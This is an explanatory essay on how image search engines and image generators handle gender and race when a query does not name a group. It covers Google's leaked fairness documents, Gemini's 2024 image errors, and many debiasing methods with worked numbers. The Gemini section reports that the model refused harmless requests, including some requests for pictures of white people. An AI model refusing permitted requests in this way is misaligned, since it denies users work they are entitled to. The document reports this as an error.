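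The passage shows that somebody at Google classed an accurate page of results as unfair, but not that Google changed such a page. In the summer before the leak, the pictures for "chief executive" still showed a much smaller share of women than the workforce had, which is hard to reconcile with Google already pushing that query towards balance.

Still, the document gives the critics some support. It defines algorithmic unfairness as unjust or prejudicial treatment of people related to characteristics such as race or gender. Its verdict on the CEO page rests on the assumption that accurately showing a job dominated by men treats women unjustly, which reasonable people dispute. Jen Gennai, Google's head of responsible innovation, told an undercover Project Veritas operative that her definition of fairness was about "historically marginalized communities". That is a defensible view of justice,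 but many Google users don't hold it.

Google's replies didn't address this point. Gennai wrote that she had used "imprecise language" in a casual chat and had no part in the products she discussed, according to the Washington Examiner. Maggie Stanphill, a Google director, testified the day after the leak that the company considers itself a neutral public forum, according to the U.S. Senate transcript. She wasn't familiar with the documents, but said she disagreed with a line from another leaked slide, where the author proposed that Google "intervene for fairness".

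Cruz then asked in writing how Google defines fairness, who decides when it outweighs accuracy, and whether Google tells users. Bhatia didn't dispute the leaked text or answer those questions, but wrote that Google doesn't manipulate results or modify products to promote a political ideology. That doesn't answer the objection, because a company could consider equal numbers of men and women good design, without any ideology, and still be imposing a standard that searchers hadn't chosen.

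His statement that Google's algorithms don't use social desirability as a factor is more relevant. If it covered every stage of image search, Google was not correcting the mix of people for the good of society in 2019, though outsiders could not check this. In early 2017, after President Trump's order restricting travel from several mostly Muslim countries, some employees proposed ways to counter what they considered prejudiced results for words such as "Islam" and "Mexico". Bhatia wrote that Google never implemented any of these proposals.

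### What went wrong with Gemini

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot generated pictures of the wrong people because of a deliberate attempt at diversity. It produced pictures of Black men when users asked for America's Founding Fathers, and of Black and Asian people in uniform when they asked for German soldiers of 1943. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google soon stopped it from generating any pictures of people.

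Fortune (2024) reported that critics blamed the political opinions of Jack Krawczyk, who led the product. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the company had always tried to provide "helpful, accurate, and unbiased information". The White House later cited pictures of this kind in an order on AI neutrality.

Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive then in charge of search, explained the cause in a company blog post. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests that clearly shouldn't produce one. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. He defended the original aim. Someone who asks for football players may well want to see various kinds of people, he wrote, but someone who asks for a white veterinarian with a dog should get that.

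On this account, the target was sound and Google applied it to the wrong requests. That explains the Founding Fathers images well, because the phrase refers to particular men whose appearance is on record. An image of a Black Founding Father is irrelevant to the request, just as a mixed couple is irrelevant to a search for "white couple". Exempting such requests would have prevented those errors, and Gemini could still have shown a range of people walking dogs.

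The critic can accept all of this and still object to Google's aim. Raghavan explained why showing a range of people was wrong for the Founding Fathers, but his reason for wanting a range elsewhere was a guess about what users want. The range serves users if that guess is right, but if Google wanted it for other reasons, its account of the error doesn't justify the aim.

Deciding which requests are open is also harder than the example of the Founding Fathers suggests. If someone asks for "a US senator from the 1800s", a picture of a Black senator would be unusual but not false, because two Black men served in the Senate in the 1870s. A picture of a woman would be false, because no woman served until 1922. A general instruction to show a range of people would therefore get this request wrong, and an instruction to show only the typical senator would leave out the two who were Black.

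Gemini is therefore strong evidence that a company can apply a target carelessly and on a huge scale, but weak evidence about whether it should have a target for "CEO". A search engine would also fail differently, because it can only choose among pictures that exist. If it applied the same target to "Founding Fathers", it might promote photographs from *Hamilton*, the musical in which Black and Latino actors play the founders. Those pictures would be real, and a few might be useful, but a page full of them would not help a pupil who wanted to know what the founders looked like.

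### What image generators show when nobody specifies

A request for "a person" tests what an image generator does when neither the user nor a web page determines who appears. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Roberto Balestri of the University of Bologna gave four such prompts, each containing the word "photorealistic", to Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, as available in January 2026. He ran each prompt 400 times on each model, producing 3,200 pictures, and used software to estimate the gender, race and age of the people in them.

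| Prompt | Men in GPT's pictures | Men in Gemini's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Overall, 93.7% of the people Gemini depicted were women, and 70.6% of those GPT depicted were men. Most English speakers would treat the four prompts as interchangeable here, yet changing "a human being" to "someone" shifted GPT's results from almost all men to mostly women. It is hard to argue that users had asked for either result.

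The software classed about 96% of the people as white for each model. It classed no one in Gemini's 1,600 pictures as Black or Asian, and in GPT's pictures it classed 38 people as Black and six as Asian. The share of white people may be too high. Gemini's pictures of "a person" averaged 5.1 on the Monk scale, close to the middle, so the software may have counted some people as white whom a human rater would have called Latino or Middle Eastern. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* also links some of the darker readings to blush and warm make-up on the women's faces. Neither explanation would make the people in these pictures a varied group.

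Balestri suggests that Gemini's surplus of women may come from overcorrecting a male bias in the training data. GPT may stay closer to what it learned from the web. The test can't confirm this, because he saw only the pictures, not how the companies trained the models. The explanation also fits gender much better than race. Two years after Google had to apologise for a model that put Black people in pictures where they were out of place, a Google model included none in 1,600 pictures where they would have been suitable. If Google was still aiming for a range of races, it didn't achieve one in these pictures.

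These results weaken the idea that a company stays neutral if it sets no target. A critic who tells a search engine to return what exists can point to the indexed pictures. For an image generator, the same instruction has no clear meaning, and training will produce some demographic mix whether or not anyone chose it. The critic can still argue that an accidental mix is less objectionable than a deliberate one, since nobody is using it to change the user's mind. That argument is weaker once a company has measured the mix and decided to keep it.

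### Three people who type "CEO"

Much of the disagreement comes from imagining different searchers. Suppose three people type "CEO" into an image search engine. One is making a slide and needs a picture the audience will recognise at once. Another is a child who has just heard the word and wants to know what it means. The third is researching who runs companies.

The person making the slide needs one good picture. If they think the audience will recognise a man in a suit most easily, even an equal split does them little harm, because a page with ten men and ten women still has ten men to choose from. They might be worse off if they had to type "male CEO", because that search could fail for the same reason as "white couple".

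The child looks at the page as a whole. If all 20 pictures show men, the child may conclude that being a man is part of what "CEO" means, which is a mistake about the word as well as the workforce. Four or five women would be enough to prevent that mistake. With ten, the child might think that women run half of all companies. Some parents would welcome the encouragement and others would prefer an accurate impression, and the company can't know which parents want which.

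A researcher who wants to know what percentage of chief executives are women should use employment statistics rather than a page of image results. Even if an engine picked 20 chief executives at random from a group that is 28% women, the page would usually show between two and nine women. If the researcher is instead studying how the web portrays executives, a correction they don't know about will spoil the evidence.

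The engine receives the same three letters from all of them, so it has a reason to vary the page that involves no view about who ought to appear. An invented example shows how far that reason goes. Of 100 people who type "CEO", 60 would accept a suitable picture of anyone, 25 need a man and 15 need a woman. Each picture of an acceptable person has an even chance of suiting them in other respects, such as the pose or the background. If a page has n pictures of women, the chance that at least one of them will suit someone who needs a woman is

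1 − (1/2)ⁿ

| Women among 20 pictures | Searchers out of 100 who find what they need |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0 |
| 1 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 98.1 |
| 5 | 99.5 |
| 10 | almost 100 |

Going from no women to five helps between 14% and 15% of people, and the critic has no grounds to object, because the change is only meant to give people what they searched for. Going from five to ten helps less than 0.5%. A company that wants ten can no longer say it is simply answering the query, though it can still appeal to the child's ambitions or the future of the workforce.

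## Correcting the training data and the model

A company that has decided how many women a results page for "CEO" should show can act before anyone types the query. It can change the pictures and captions a model learns from, or the embeddings the trained model produces. Either change can affect every query, so one that improves the results for "CEO" may make those for "female CEO" worse. Each also involves a judgement about who should appear, even if engineers record it only as a weight or a probability.

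### Adding and removing pictures

Suppose a collection has 90 pictures of male programmers and 10 of female programmers. An engineer can equalize the numbers by adding 80 pictures of women or removing 80 of men. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) considered both options for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures used to train many vision models. Adding more pictures looked unpromising because ImageNet's pictures had come from search engines whose results were already skewed.

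Yang and colleagues proposed a web page where a user would choose a category, such as "programmer", and a target distribution of gender, skin colour or age. Software would then remove pictures of overrepresented groups until the rest matched the target. Someone training a program to work equally well for men and women might choose equal numbers, while someone who wanted the pictures to reflect the real population might choose the proportions in a census.

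Removing pictures wastes a lot of data. The software would also discard a tenth of the smaller group, to stop people from working out how the team had labelled the removed pictures. Of the 100 programmers, only nine men and nine women would remain. Balancing gender and skin colour together would leave too few pictures, so the proposal handled one attribute at a time.

Equal shares also suit some categories better than others. Crowd workers labelled 100 pictures in each of 139 categories, and on average 6.2% of the labels for skin colour were "dark". For "first lady" the figure was 51.9%, because most of the pictures showed Michelle Obama. An even split between light, medium and dark skin may be a sensible target for "programmer", but it is less suitable for "first lady", which refers to a short list of real women.

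Under this proposal, each researcher could get a version of ImageNet with the demographic mix they wanted. But users of a search engine generally share one model, so somebody has to choose the mix for all of them.

### Reweighting after a filter

An engineer can also keep every picture and make some count for more during training. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, published in 2022, describes how the company accidentally skewed the training data for an image generator by filtering out violent and sexual pictures. The filters cut the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14%, but of "man" by only 6%. When asked for "a ceo", a model trained on the unfiltered data produced more men than women, and one trained on the filtered data produced almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised settings more often, and that the filters might be biased.

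It explained the remedy with a collection of pictures, half of cats and half of dogs. A filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, leaving two cats for every dog. Doubling the penalty for errors on dog pictures has the same effect as showing each dog twice, so the model learns as if the numbers were still equal.

For real pictures, OpenAI didn't have to list the groups. It trained a small classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection. A picture that the classifier rated 80% likely to come from the unfiltered collection got a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their original values.

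This method needs no labels for gender or race, but it can only restore the mix that existed before the filter. OpenAI wrote that fixing biases in the original data was a harder problem, and did not address it. It therefore aimed to match the mix it had found on the web, which had more male than female chief executives. A search company that filters its training data for the same good reasons could similarly skew it without noticing.

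### Does balanced data make search worse?

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained more than 150 versions of CLIP, most on a billion image-text pairs each, to test the effects of balancing the training data. They distinguished representation bias, the gap between a group's share of the data and a target share, from association bias, the difference between groups in how often a label applies. If 20% of the men in a collection are managers and 5% of the women are, the association bias for "manager" is 15 percentage points, even if the collection has as many women as men.

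The method by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and keeps examples at random according to those weights, so that both biases fall below a chosen limit. It discarded about 10% of the data. They leave the target shares for the user to choose because the right ones may depend on the context.

Balancing the training data reduced both biases in the model. Representation bias depended mostly on the data used at the end of training, so using balanced data for the final tenth was enough to reduce it. Association bias fell gradually with the amount of balanced data, regardless of when in training it was used. The results of a search for "manager" depend on associations, so a company can't expect to correct them with a short round of extra training.

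Other words can also reintroduce an association. A model trained on data with equal numbers of male and female pilots may still link pilots with men, because cockpits look like machinery, which appears more often with men in other pictures. The researchers therefore balanced gender against related words such as "computer" and "briefcase" too. This reduced the model's gender skew on pictures that gave no clue to gender, but it made the associations between gender and occupations worse, probably because the method couldn't satisfy so many constraints at once.

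On average, balancing the training data improved object classification but made retrieval worse. This is probably because balancing removed a disproportionate number of pictures with people in them, which left fewer for training the models. More than 40% of the pictures in the COCO retrieval test contain people, while few in the classification tests do.

The loss disappeared when the team used a newer type of model, SigLIP, and first discarded pairs whose text didn't fit the picture. The right picture for a text was among the model's top five results 73.7% of the time on COCO, up from 73.4%, and 94.9% of the time on Flickr30K, up from 94.3%. A large bias remained. When the model was given a man and a woman and had to choose which one had a given job, it picked one gender about 69% of the time for the most skewed job in one set of faces. With balanced data, that fell to 65%. This comparison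 involved only two models, but it shows that balancing the data doesn't have to make retrieval worse.

### Fair sampling, step by step

Another approach leaves the collection alone and changes which wrong answers a model practises on. A retrieval model learns by comparing a caption's true picture with a wrong one. Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, worked with a model called SCAN, whose penalty for each comparison is

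penalty = max(0, margin − score of true picture + score of wrong picture)

With a margin of 0.2, a true picture that scores 0.6 and a wrong one that scores 0.5, the penalty is 0.1, and training pushes the two scores apart. If the wrong picture scores 0.3, the penalty is 0 and nothing changes. Fair sampling adds a rule for choosing the wrong picture:

1. Sort the pictures in each batch into those that show only men, those that show only women, and the rest.
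2. Check whether the caption names a gender.
3. If it doesn't, as in "a person is cooking", use a wrong picture of a man half the time and one of a woman half the time.
4. If it does, choose the wrong picture in the usual way, so that the model still learns the difference between "man" and "woman".

The value judgement is in the third step, where "half" makes equal shares the standard for two genders. The fourth step protects demographic queries.

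It isn't obvious why this works. In a collection with more men, the rule uses pictures of women as wrong answers more often than before, which one might expect to lower their scores. Wang and colleagues argue that drawing wrong answers mostly from the majority group leads to discrimination, but the drop in skew in their tests is a better reason to take the method seriously.

The skew fell only slightly. On Flickr30K, among the top ten pictures that showed only one gender, men's average share fell from about 70% to 68%. The share of queries for which the caption's original picture came first fell from 41.4% to 35.8%. On a COCO test, the skew also fell slightly, but the share of queries with the original picture first rose from 47.7% to 49.7%. These results come from a mixture that gave fair sampling a weight of 40%, because applying it fully reduced accuracy too much. The skew measure lets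 a query that returns mostly men cancel out one that returns mostly women, which AbsBias does not.

### Naming the unmarked group in captions

Balancing the people shown in the training images does not fix captions that describe a white couple as just "a couple". Software could rewrite those captions, or a search engine could store its own description beside the original in its index.

In the invented collection described earlier, "white" appeared in 1% of the captions for 900 white couples and 30% of those for 100 mixed couples, so 77% of the matches for "white couple" were mixed. If rewritten captions contained the word 60% of the time for both groups, the engine would find 540 white couples and 60 mixed ones. The mixed share would fall to 10%, the same as in the collection. To remove the remaining errors, the rewritten captions would also have to record which person each word describes.

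The engine could treat all groups alike by deleting race from every caption instead, but then a search for "black couple" would fail too.

Rewritten captions should also change what a model learns. CLIP matches white faces to the plain label "person" far more often than it does other faces, and the review in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* notes a similar skew toward male faces. A model trained on captions that named every group should be less likely to form such defaults. But both findings come from models that were already trained, so they don't show how much of the skew new captions would remove.

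Recaptioning can be done without a target for how many white people should appear, but someone has to decide who looks white and record that judgment in the captions of photographs of strangers who may not want it there.

### Taking gender out of an embedding

A company that can't afford to retrain its model can edit the embeddings. Wang and colleagues did this by deleting the numbers that reveal most about gender. They measured this with mutual information:

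I(X; G) = Σ P(x, g) × log₂ [P(x, g) / (P(x) × P(g))]

Here X is one of the numbers in the embedding, G is the gender label, and the sum runs over every combination of their values. Suppose half the pictures show men and half show women. If X is high for every man and low for every woman, it determines the gender label, and the formula gives 1 bit. If X is high for half of each group, the formula gives 0.

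CLIP represents each picture and query as roughly 500 numbers, and researchers deleted the 100 that revealed the most about gender. On Flickr30K, men's average share of the top ten results fell from about 68% to 65%, and the picture a query was written for came first 63.9% of the time instead of 67.2%. Deleting more numbers made the search much less accurate. On a COCO test, the right picture came first for 46.1% of queries with 100 numbers deleted, but for only 11.3% with 400 deleted.

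Deleting whole numbers from an embedding is crude because gender may be spread over many of them. In an invented example with two numbers per embedding, a picture of a male doctor is (24, 7) and one of a female doctor is (0, 25). Deleting the first number would leave 7 for the man and 25 for the woman, which still distinguishes them. Projection removes a direction instead. The difference between the two embeddings is (24, −18), and scaling it to length 1 gives the gender direction, n = (0.8, −0.6).

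Projection takes a query's embedding q and subtracts the part that lies along n:

q′ = q − (q · n) n

If "doctor" has the embedding (20, 15), then q · n = 16 − 9 = 7, so the word leans towards men. Subtracting 7 × (0.8, −0.6) = (5.6, −4.2) gives (14.4, 19.2). The table shows the cosine similarities for "doctor" and "female doctor" before and after this subtraction.

| Query | Male doctor, before | Female doctor, before | Male doctor, after | Female doctor, after |
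|---|---|---|---|---|
| "doctor" (20, 15) | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "female doctor" (7, 24) | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The first row shows the gain from projection, and the second shows the damage. Projection assumes that gender is irrelevant to what the searcher wants, which is reasonable for the query "doctor" but false for "female doctor".

### Methods from November 2025 to March 2026

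Later methods try to remove more of the skew with less damage. In a November 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues reported that a simple classifier could tell the gender of a face 95% of the time from the original embeddings of one version of CLIP. An earlier method, which replaced the 100 most revealing of 512 numbers with neutral values, only lowered this to 94%. Zhao and colleagues instead trained a classifier, removed the directions it relied on, trained another on what was left, and repeated the process. Removing five directions cut the classifier's accuracy to 68%, and removing ten cut it to 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

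For search, they removed five directions and then added back an average taken from pictures whose gender the software found hard to judge. For that version of CLIP, Skew measured against the pool fell from 0.17 to 0.07 on Flickr30K, and retrieval improved slightly. For another model, XVLM, Skew fell only from 0.24 to 0.19, and the original picture ranked first 79.1% of the time, down from 80.8%. The Skew figures varied a lot between runs, so small differences between methods mean little.

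In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (February 2026), An, Jang and colleagues tried to find the parts of a model that respond to particular groups. They trained a second network to rewrite each embedding as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. For each group, they switched off the strongest entry among those active for at least 90% of that group's examples but less than 90% of any other group's. When they edited only the text side of one version of CLIP, skew in searches for occupations in a set of faces, measured against equal shares, fell from 0.34 to 0.16. In another version, the same edit made searches for activities more skewed.

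They blended the edited embedding with the original. When the edited version made up 60% of the blend on the image side, accuracy on an easy object-recognition test fell from 99.5% to 97.5%. With the edited version alone, it fell to 59.1%.

*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses no labelled pictures. A language model rewrites "a photo of a doctor" as "a photo of a male doctor", "a photo of a masculine doctor" and so on, and does the same for women. The method averages the embeddings for each gender and takes the difference as the gender direction. It then moves an embedding part of the way towards full projection, and a formula sets how far. In the invented example, the lean of "doctor" towards men would fall from 0.28 of the embedding's length to 0.11. This leaves 39% of the lean and causes 39% of the change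 in meaning that full projection would cause. The formula gives equal weight to these two proportions, a compromise that a searcher or a critic might not accept.

Lian and colleagues compared several methods on Flickr30K. The skew in the table is the logarithm of the ratio of the overrepresented gender's share of the top 1,000 results to its share of the pool, averaged over queries.

| Method | Skew | Original picture in the top five |
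|---|---|---|
| CLIP unchanged | 0.203 | 91.0% |
| Full projection, queries only | 0.141 | 84.4% |
| Deleting numbers, as in Wang and colleagues | 0.117 | 87.7% |
| Lian and colleagues | 0.118 | 90.4% |

A skew of 0.203 means the overrepresented gender was typically about 22.5% more common in the results than in the pool. The last two methods cut that to about 12.5%, but one lost 3.3 points in retrieval and the other lost 0.6. On COCO, where the groups combined gender and skin tone, Lian and colleagues' method lost 2.7 points.

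Retrieval scores of this kind count a search as a failure unless it finds the one picture the caption came from. Someone who types "CEO" isn't looking for one particular picture, so a method could score lower here without making the page less useful. The scores can also miss damage, because researchers often remove gender from the test captions. A model that could no longer distinguish "father" from "mother" might still score well.

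Combining fairness and accuracy in one score adds another judgement. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) uses a measure called ABLE:

ABLE = 2 / (1/accuracy + 1/e^(−MaxSkew))

MaxSkew here measures how far the most overrepresented group dominates the results. A model with 60% accuracy and a MaxSkew of 0.30 scores 0.66. If a correction lowers MaxSkew to 0.10, accuracy can fall to about 52% before the score drops below 0.66, but nobody asked searchers whether they would accept that trade-off.

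### Queries that name a group

The damage to "female doctor" in the worked example also occurs in practice, although the clearest measurement comes from image generation. Lian and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for people of a stated gender in the five occupations where the images matched the request worst. The unchanged model got the gender right 75.4% of the time, compared with 74.6% under their partial method and 53.4%, close to chance, under full projection. A search engine that projected every query could fail in the same way because it would rely on similar text embeddings.

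Removing information about one attribute can also damage information about another. When Zhao and colleagues removed ten directions that revealed race, the classifier's accuracy on gender fell from 95% to 68%. A company that erased race from its embeddings might therefore unintentionally make searches for "woman" worse.

One remedy is to edit only the queries that don't specify the attribute. SANER, an earlier method that An and colleagues used for comparison, removes demographic information only from texts that don't mention it. The search engine has to recognise those texts. A list of words would catch "female doctor", but it might treat "black" in a request for black-and-white portraits as a race, and it could miss words such as "bride" and "priest" that suggest a gender without stating it.

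### The pool stays as it was

Even a perfect edit to the model changes only how it scores the pictures in the pool. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 equally suitable pictures of chief executives, 110 of them women. A model that ignores gender will put about two women on a page of 20, because women make up 11% of the pool. This is why Kong and colleagues' corrected results for "engineer" were still skewed towards men.

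That page has no skew by Lian and colleagues' measure, which compares the results with the pool. To match the workforce or show equal numbers, the engine would have to consider gender when selecting pictures, or find more pictures of women.

### Labelling the people in the pictures

Most of these methods require knowing who is in the training pictures, or at least in a sample of them. Yang and colleagues judged that, of the attributes covered by US anti-discrimination law, only colour, gender and age could be seen in a photograph. They used skin colour in place of race and had workers label gender as "male", "female" or "unsure". Workers chose "unsure" for 16.5% of the pictures of scuba divers, whose suits hid the usual clues.

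The labels record how strangers see someone, which may differ from how the person identifies. Yang and colleagues decided not to publish theirs because a wrong label could distress the person in the photograph. As a result, outsiders can't check the labels or use them to test how well other models work for each group.

Wang and colleagues took gender from captions instead. They labeled a picture male if at least one of its captions used a masculine word and none used a feminine one. They warned that missing words could corrupt these labels, and that careless use of their methods could produce a less equal search engine. If used for race, the approach would almost completely fail to identify white people, because annotators so rarely mention that someone is white.

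OpenAI's method and that of Lian and colleagues work without labelling people by group, but both rely on assumptions about groups. OpenAI's method takes the mix of groups in the unfiltered data as given, while the other relies on the meaning of "masculine" that a language model has learned. Researchers also need labels to check whether either method has worked.

### Which changes could repair "white couple"

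Recaptioning is the most direct fix because it adds the missing word. It would help a word-matching engine as soon as the new descriptions were indexed, and it could help a model trained on them. The engine would still make mistakes about people whose race is unclear from a photograph.

Adding pictures of white couples with the usual captions would be a very inefficient fix. The invented collection would need 3,000 white couples, up from 900, before they made up even half the matches for "white couple". About 97% of all its couples would then be white, so the plain query "couple" would return fewer mixed couples than before.

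Restoring the mix that existed before filtering doesn't help either, because the captions lacked the word "white" from the start. Balancing associations could make the problem worse if an engineer included "white" among the labels to balance. The method would push the word toward being equally common in captions for people of every race, and the model would learn that it has no connection to the race of the person pictured.

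Fair sampling, as Wang and colleagues designed it, does not apply to captions that name a group. An engineer could adapt it by using pictures of mixed couples as wrong matches for captions that actually describe a white couple, which would train the model to avoid the mistake that searchers complained about. This would correct relevance without setting a target for who should appear, but it would need reliable labels and enough captions that use the word "white" correctly.

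Removing race from the embeddings would be the worst choice for "white couple", because the query would then match couples of every race about equally well. The same edit could improve the results for "American family", because the searcher didn't mention race and the model would no longer rank families lower for not being white.

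## Correcting the ranking at the time of the search

A search engine can re-rank its results, changing which of the scored pictures it shows or their order, without changing its model. Unlike an edit to the model, re-ranking can raise the share of women on the page for "CEO" above their share of the pool. The engine can also apply re-ranking to some queries and not others.

A search engine needs three inputs to change the mix of people in its results by re-ranking. The first is a rule for which queries leave the mix unspecified, so that it corrects "CEO" but not "female CEO". The second is a demographic label for each picture it might show, which brings the problems of labelling strangers. The third is a target, such as equal numbers from each group or each group's share of the workforce.

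### What each extra woman costs

Suppose a results page has room for eight pictures of chief executives. The pool has eight pictures of men, with relevance scores from 0.95 down to 0.88 in steps of 0.01, and four pictures of women, with scores of 0.90, 0.86, 0.82 and 0.78. Only one of the eight highest-scoring pictures shows a woman. To show more women, the engine replaces the lowest-scoring picture of a man on the page with the next highest-scoring picture of a woman.

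| Women among the eight | Latest swap | Mean relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.918 |
| 2 | a woman at 0.86 for a man at 0.89 | 0.914 |
| 3 | a woman at 0.82 for a man at 0.90 | 0.904 |
| 4 | a woman at 0.78 for a man at 0.91 | 0.888 |

Two women out of eight is close to women's share of American chief executives, and including them lowers the results' total score very little. Including four lowers it about eight times as much, because each added picture of a woman scores lower than the one before and replaces a higher-scoring picture of a man. In a pool with hundreds of good pictures of women, their scores would fall more slowly, and adding even the fourth might barely lower the total.

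### Pairing the best man with the best woman

Kong and colleagues aim for equal numbers. They reserve their method for gender-neutral queries, but in their tests they chose those queries themselves, so the software never had to recognise one. It works as follows:

1. Sort the pool into pictures of men, pictures of women, and pictures in which gender is unclear or doesn't apply.
2. Find the picture with the highest score in each group.
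3. Average the scores of the top man and the top woman. If the average is higher than the score of the top picture in the third group, add the man and the woman to the results. Otherwise add the picture from the third group.
4. Remove the chosen pictures from the pool and repeat until the page is full.

In the invented pool, the four possible pairs average 0.925, 0.90, 0.875 and 0.85. If the pool also held two pictures of executives seen from behind, scoring 0.87 and 0.86, both would rank above the fourth pair. The page would then show three men, three women and the two people seen from behind.

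Kong and colleagues tested the method on the Google results that Kay's team had collected for 45 occupations, using labels from several sources. An AbsBias of 0 means equal numbers.

| Source of the gender labels | AbsBias in the top 100 | Correct pictures found |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.62 | 58.3% |
| A trained classifier | 0.14 | 50.3% |
| CLIP, comparing each picture with "male" and "female" versions of the query | 0.06 | 46.1% |
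| Human annotators | 0 | 49.1% |

An AbsBias of 0.62 means that about 81 of every 100 pictures show one gender and 19 the other, and an AbsBias of 0.06 means a split of about 53 to 47. Labels from CLIP worked well for gender but much less well for skin tone. On a second set of occupations, they reduced AbsBias for skin tone only from 0.50 to 0.26, while a trained classifier reduced it to 0.10.

The fall in correct pictures is hard to interpret, because a picture counts as correct only if Google had returned it for that occupation. Suppose 80 of 100 correct pictures of engineers show men. A page with 50 men and 50 women can then contain at most 70 correct pictures, even if the other 30 would suit a searcher. Those 30 might not suit, however, because once the method runs out of female engineers, it has to take women from the results for other occupations. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that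 such a shortage can bring in pictures that don't match the query, but they expect it to matter less on the web, where there are far more pictures to choose from.

The method also made the first result much less accurate. On Flickr30K, the picture that a caption described came first for 41.2% of queries, down from 67.2% without correction. It was in the top ten for 92.6%, down slightly from 93.6%. A likely reason is that the method picks a gender at random when it has an odd number of places to fill, including when it has only one.

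### Shuffling the results, with and without a target

In *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, Feng and Shah (2022) proposed three algorithms that re-rank the results a search engine has already returned.

The epsilon-greedy algorithm goes down the list and, with a fixed probability ε, swaps each picture with a random one further down. It needs neither labels nor a target.

The relevance-aware algorithm makes swaps less likely near the top. It has no access to the engine's scores, so it infers the relevance of the picture in place i from its position in a list of L pictures:

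W = (1 − i/L) / log₂(i + 1)

It then swaps the picture with probability ρ × (1 − W), where ρ controls how much it shuffles overall. In a list of 200, W is 0.995 for the first picture and 0.27 for the tenth. With ρ at 0.6, it swaps the first picture 0.3% of the time and the tenth about 44%.

The fairness-greedy algorithm needs labels and a target. Feng and Shah used real workforce shares as the target. The algorithm keeps the first picture where it is. For each later place, it finds the gender furthest below its target among the pictures already chosen and moves up the next picture of that gender. With a target of 25% women, it would put the two highest-scoring women from the invented pool in second place and in fifth or sixth.

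Feng and Shah tested the algorithms on Google's results for ten occupations, with "United States" added to each query. They compared women's share of the pictures with their share of the occupation's workforce, first for the top picture alone, then for the top two, the top three and so on up to 200, and averaged the differences. A value of 0 would mean that the two shares matched at every step. The table shows three of the queries, with ε and ρ both set to 0.6.

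| Query, with "United States" | Original | Epsilon-greedy | Relevance-aware | Fairness-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0.172 | 0.144 | 0.160 | 0.021 |
| Biologist | 0.138 | 0.071 | 0.114 | 0.018 |
| Truck driver | 0.056 | 0.088 | 0.087 | 0.007 |

Shuffling brings the mix at the top of the list closer to the mix in the whole list. That helps when the top is much more skewed than the rest, but for truck drivers it made a fairly accurate ranking worse. A University of Washington article about the research says that all three algorithms reduced the bias for "CEO United States", but this overstates how well the two that rely on chance worked. With ε at 0.2, the epsilon-greedy result was 0.175, slightly worse than no correction, and results varied a lot between runs.

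The only algorithm that worked reliably used gender labels for the people in the pictures. Feng and Shah tried five gender-detection tools to get these labels and found only Amazon's acceptable. When that tool detected faces in fewer than half of the pictures for a query, they paid people to label the pictures instead.

### Replacing the quota with a weight

An engine can also score the page as a whole, giving credit for both relevance and diversity. *MS-DPPs* (2025), which presents a recent method for diversifying image results, gives the general form:

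page score = (1 − w) × total relevance + w × diversity

The engine picks the set of pictures with the highest page score, and w sets how much diversity counts. Suppose diversity in the invented example is the number of women, up to four. If w is 0.05, adding a woman raises the page score as long as it lowers relevance by less than 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Adding the second woman lowers relevance by 0.03 and adding the third lowers it by another 0.08, so the page shows two. With w at 0.10 it shows three, and with w at 0.15 it shows four.

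The weight determines how many women appear, even if nobody specifies a number, and the result varies by query. If women's scores fell more steeply for "plumber" than for "CEO", the same weight would put fewer women on the page for "plumber", and a stereotype in the scores could be causing the steeper fall. *Fairness in Image Search* (Dash, 2023) also combined relevance and gender fairness in a re-ranker, and reported fairer rankings with competitive relevance for ten occupations.

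### Pinterest's live system

The best evidence from a working product comes from Pinterest, a site where people search for and save pictures. *Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company, which had more than 460 million monthly users at the time, broadened the range of skin tones in its results.

In Search, Pinterest applies the correction only to beauty and fashion queries. It chose these categories based on user feedback, user research and the skin-tone words that people added to their searches. A vision model estimates the range of skin tones visible in each picture before anyone searches. Silva and colleagues stress that the estimate describes the picture, and that the company does not try to predict its users' ethnicity.

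Their main measure is the share of queries for which every skin-tone range appears among the top k pictures that show skin. This is a coverage standard, so a page with seven light-skinned people and one person from each of the other ranges passes, as does an even split.

Pinterest first used a round-robin method. The engine ranks the pictures in each range separately, leaving out any below a minimum score, and then takes the top remaining picture from each list in turn. It can skip any list that runs out. The minimum score is a simple way to avoid filling places with poor matches. In the invented pool, a minimum of 0.80 would exclude the fourth woman.

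Round-robin ignores how much relevance each choice costs. Pinterest later replaced it in Search with a determinantal point process, a technique that favours sets of useful pictures that differ from one another. It gives a set of pictures the score

2θ × (total utility) + ln det(S)

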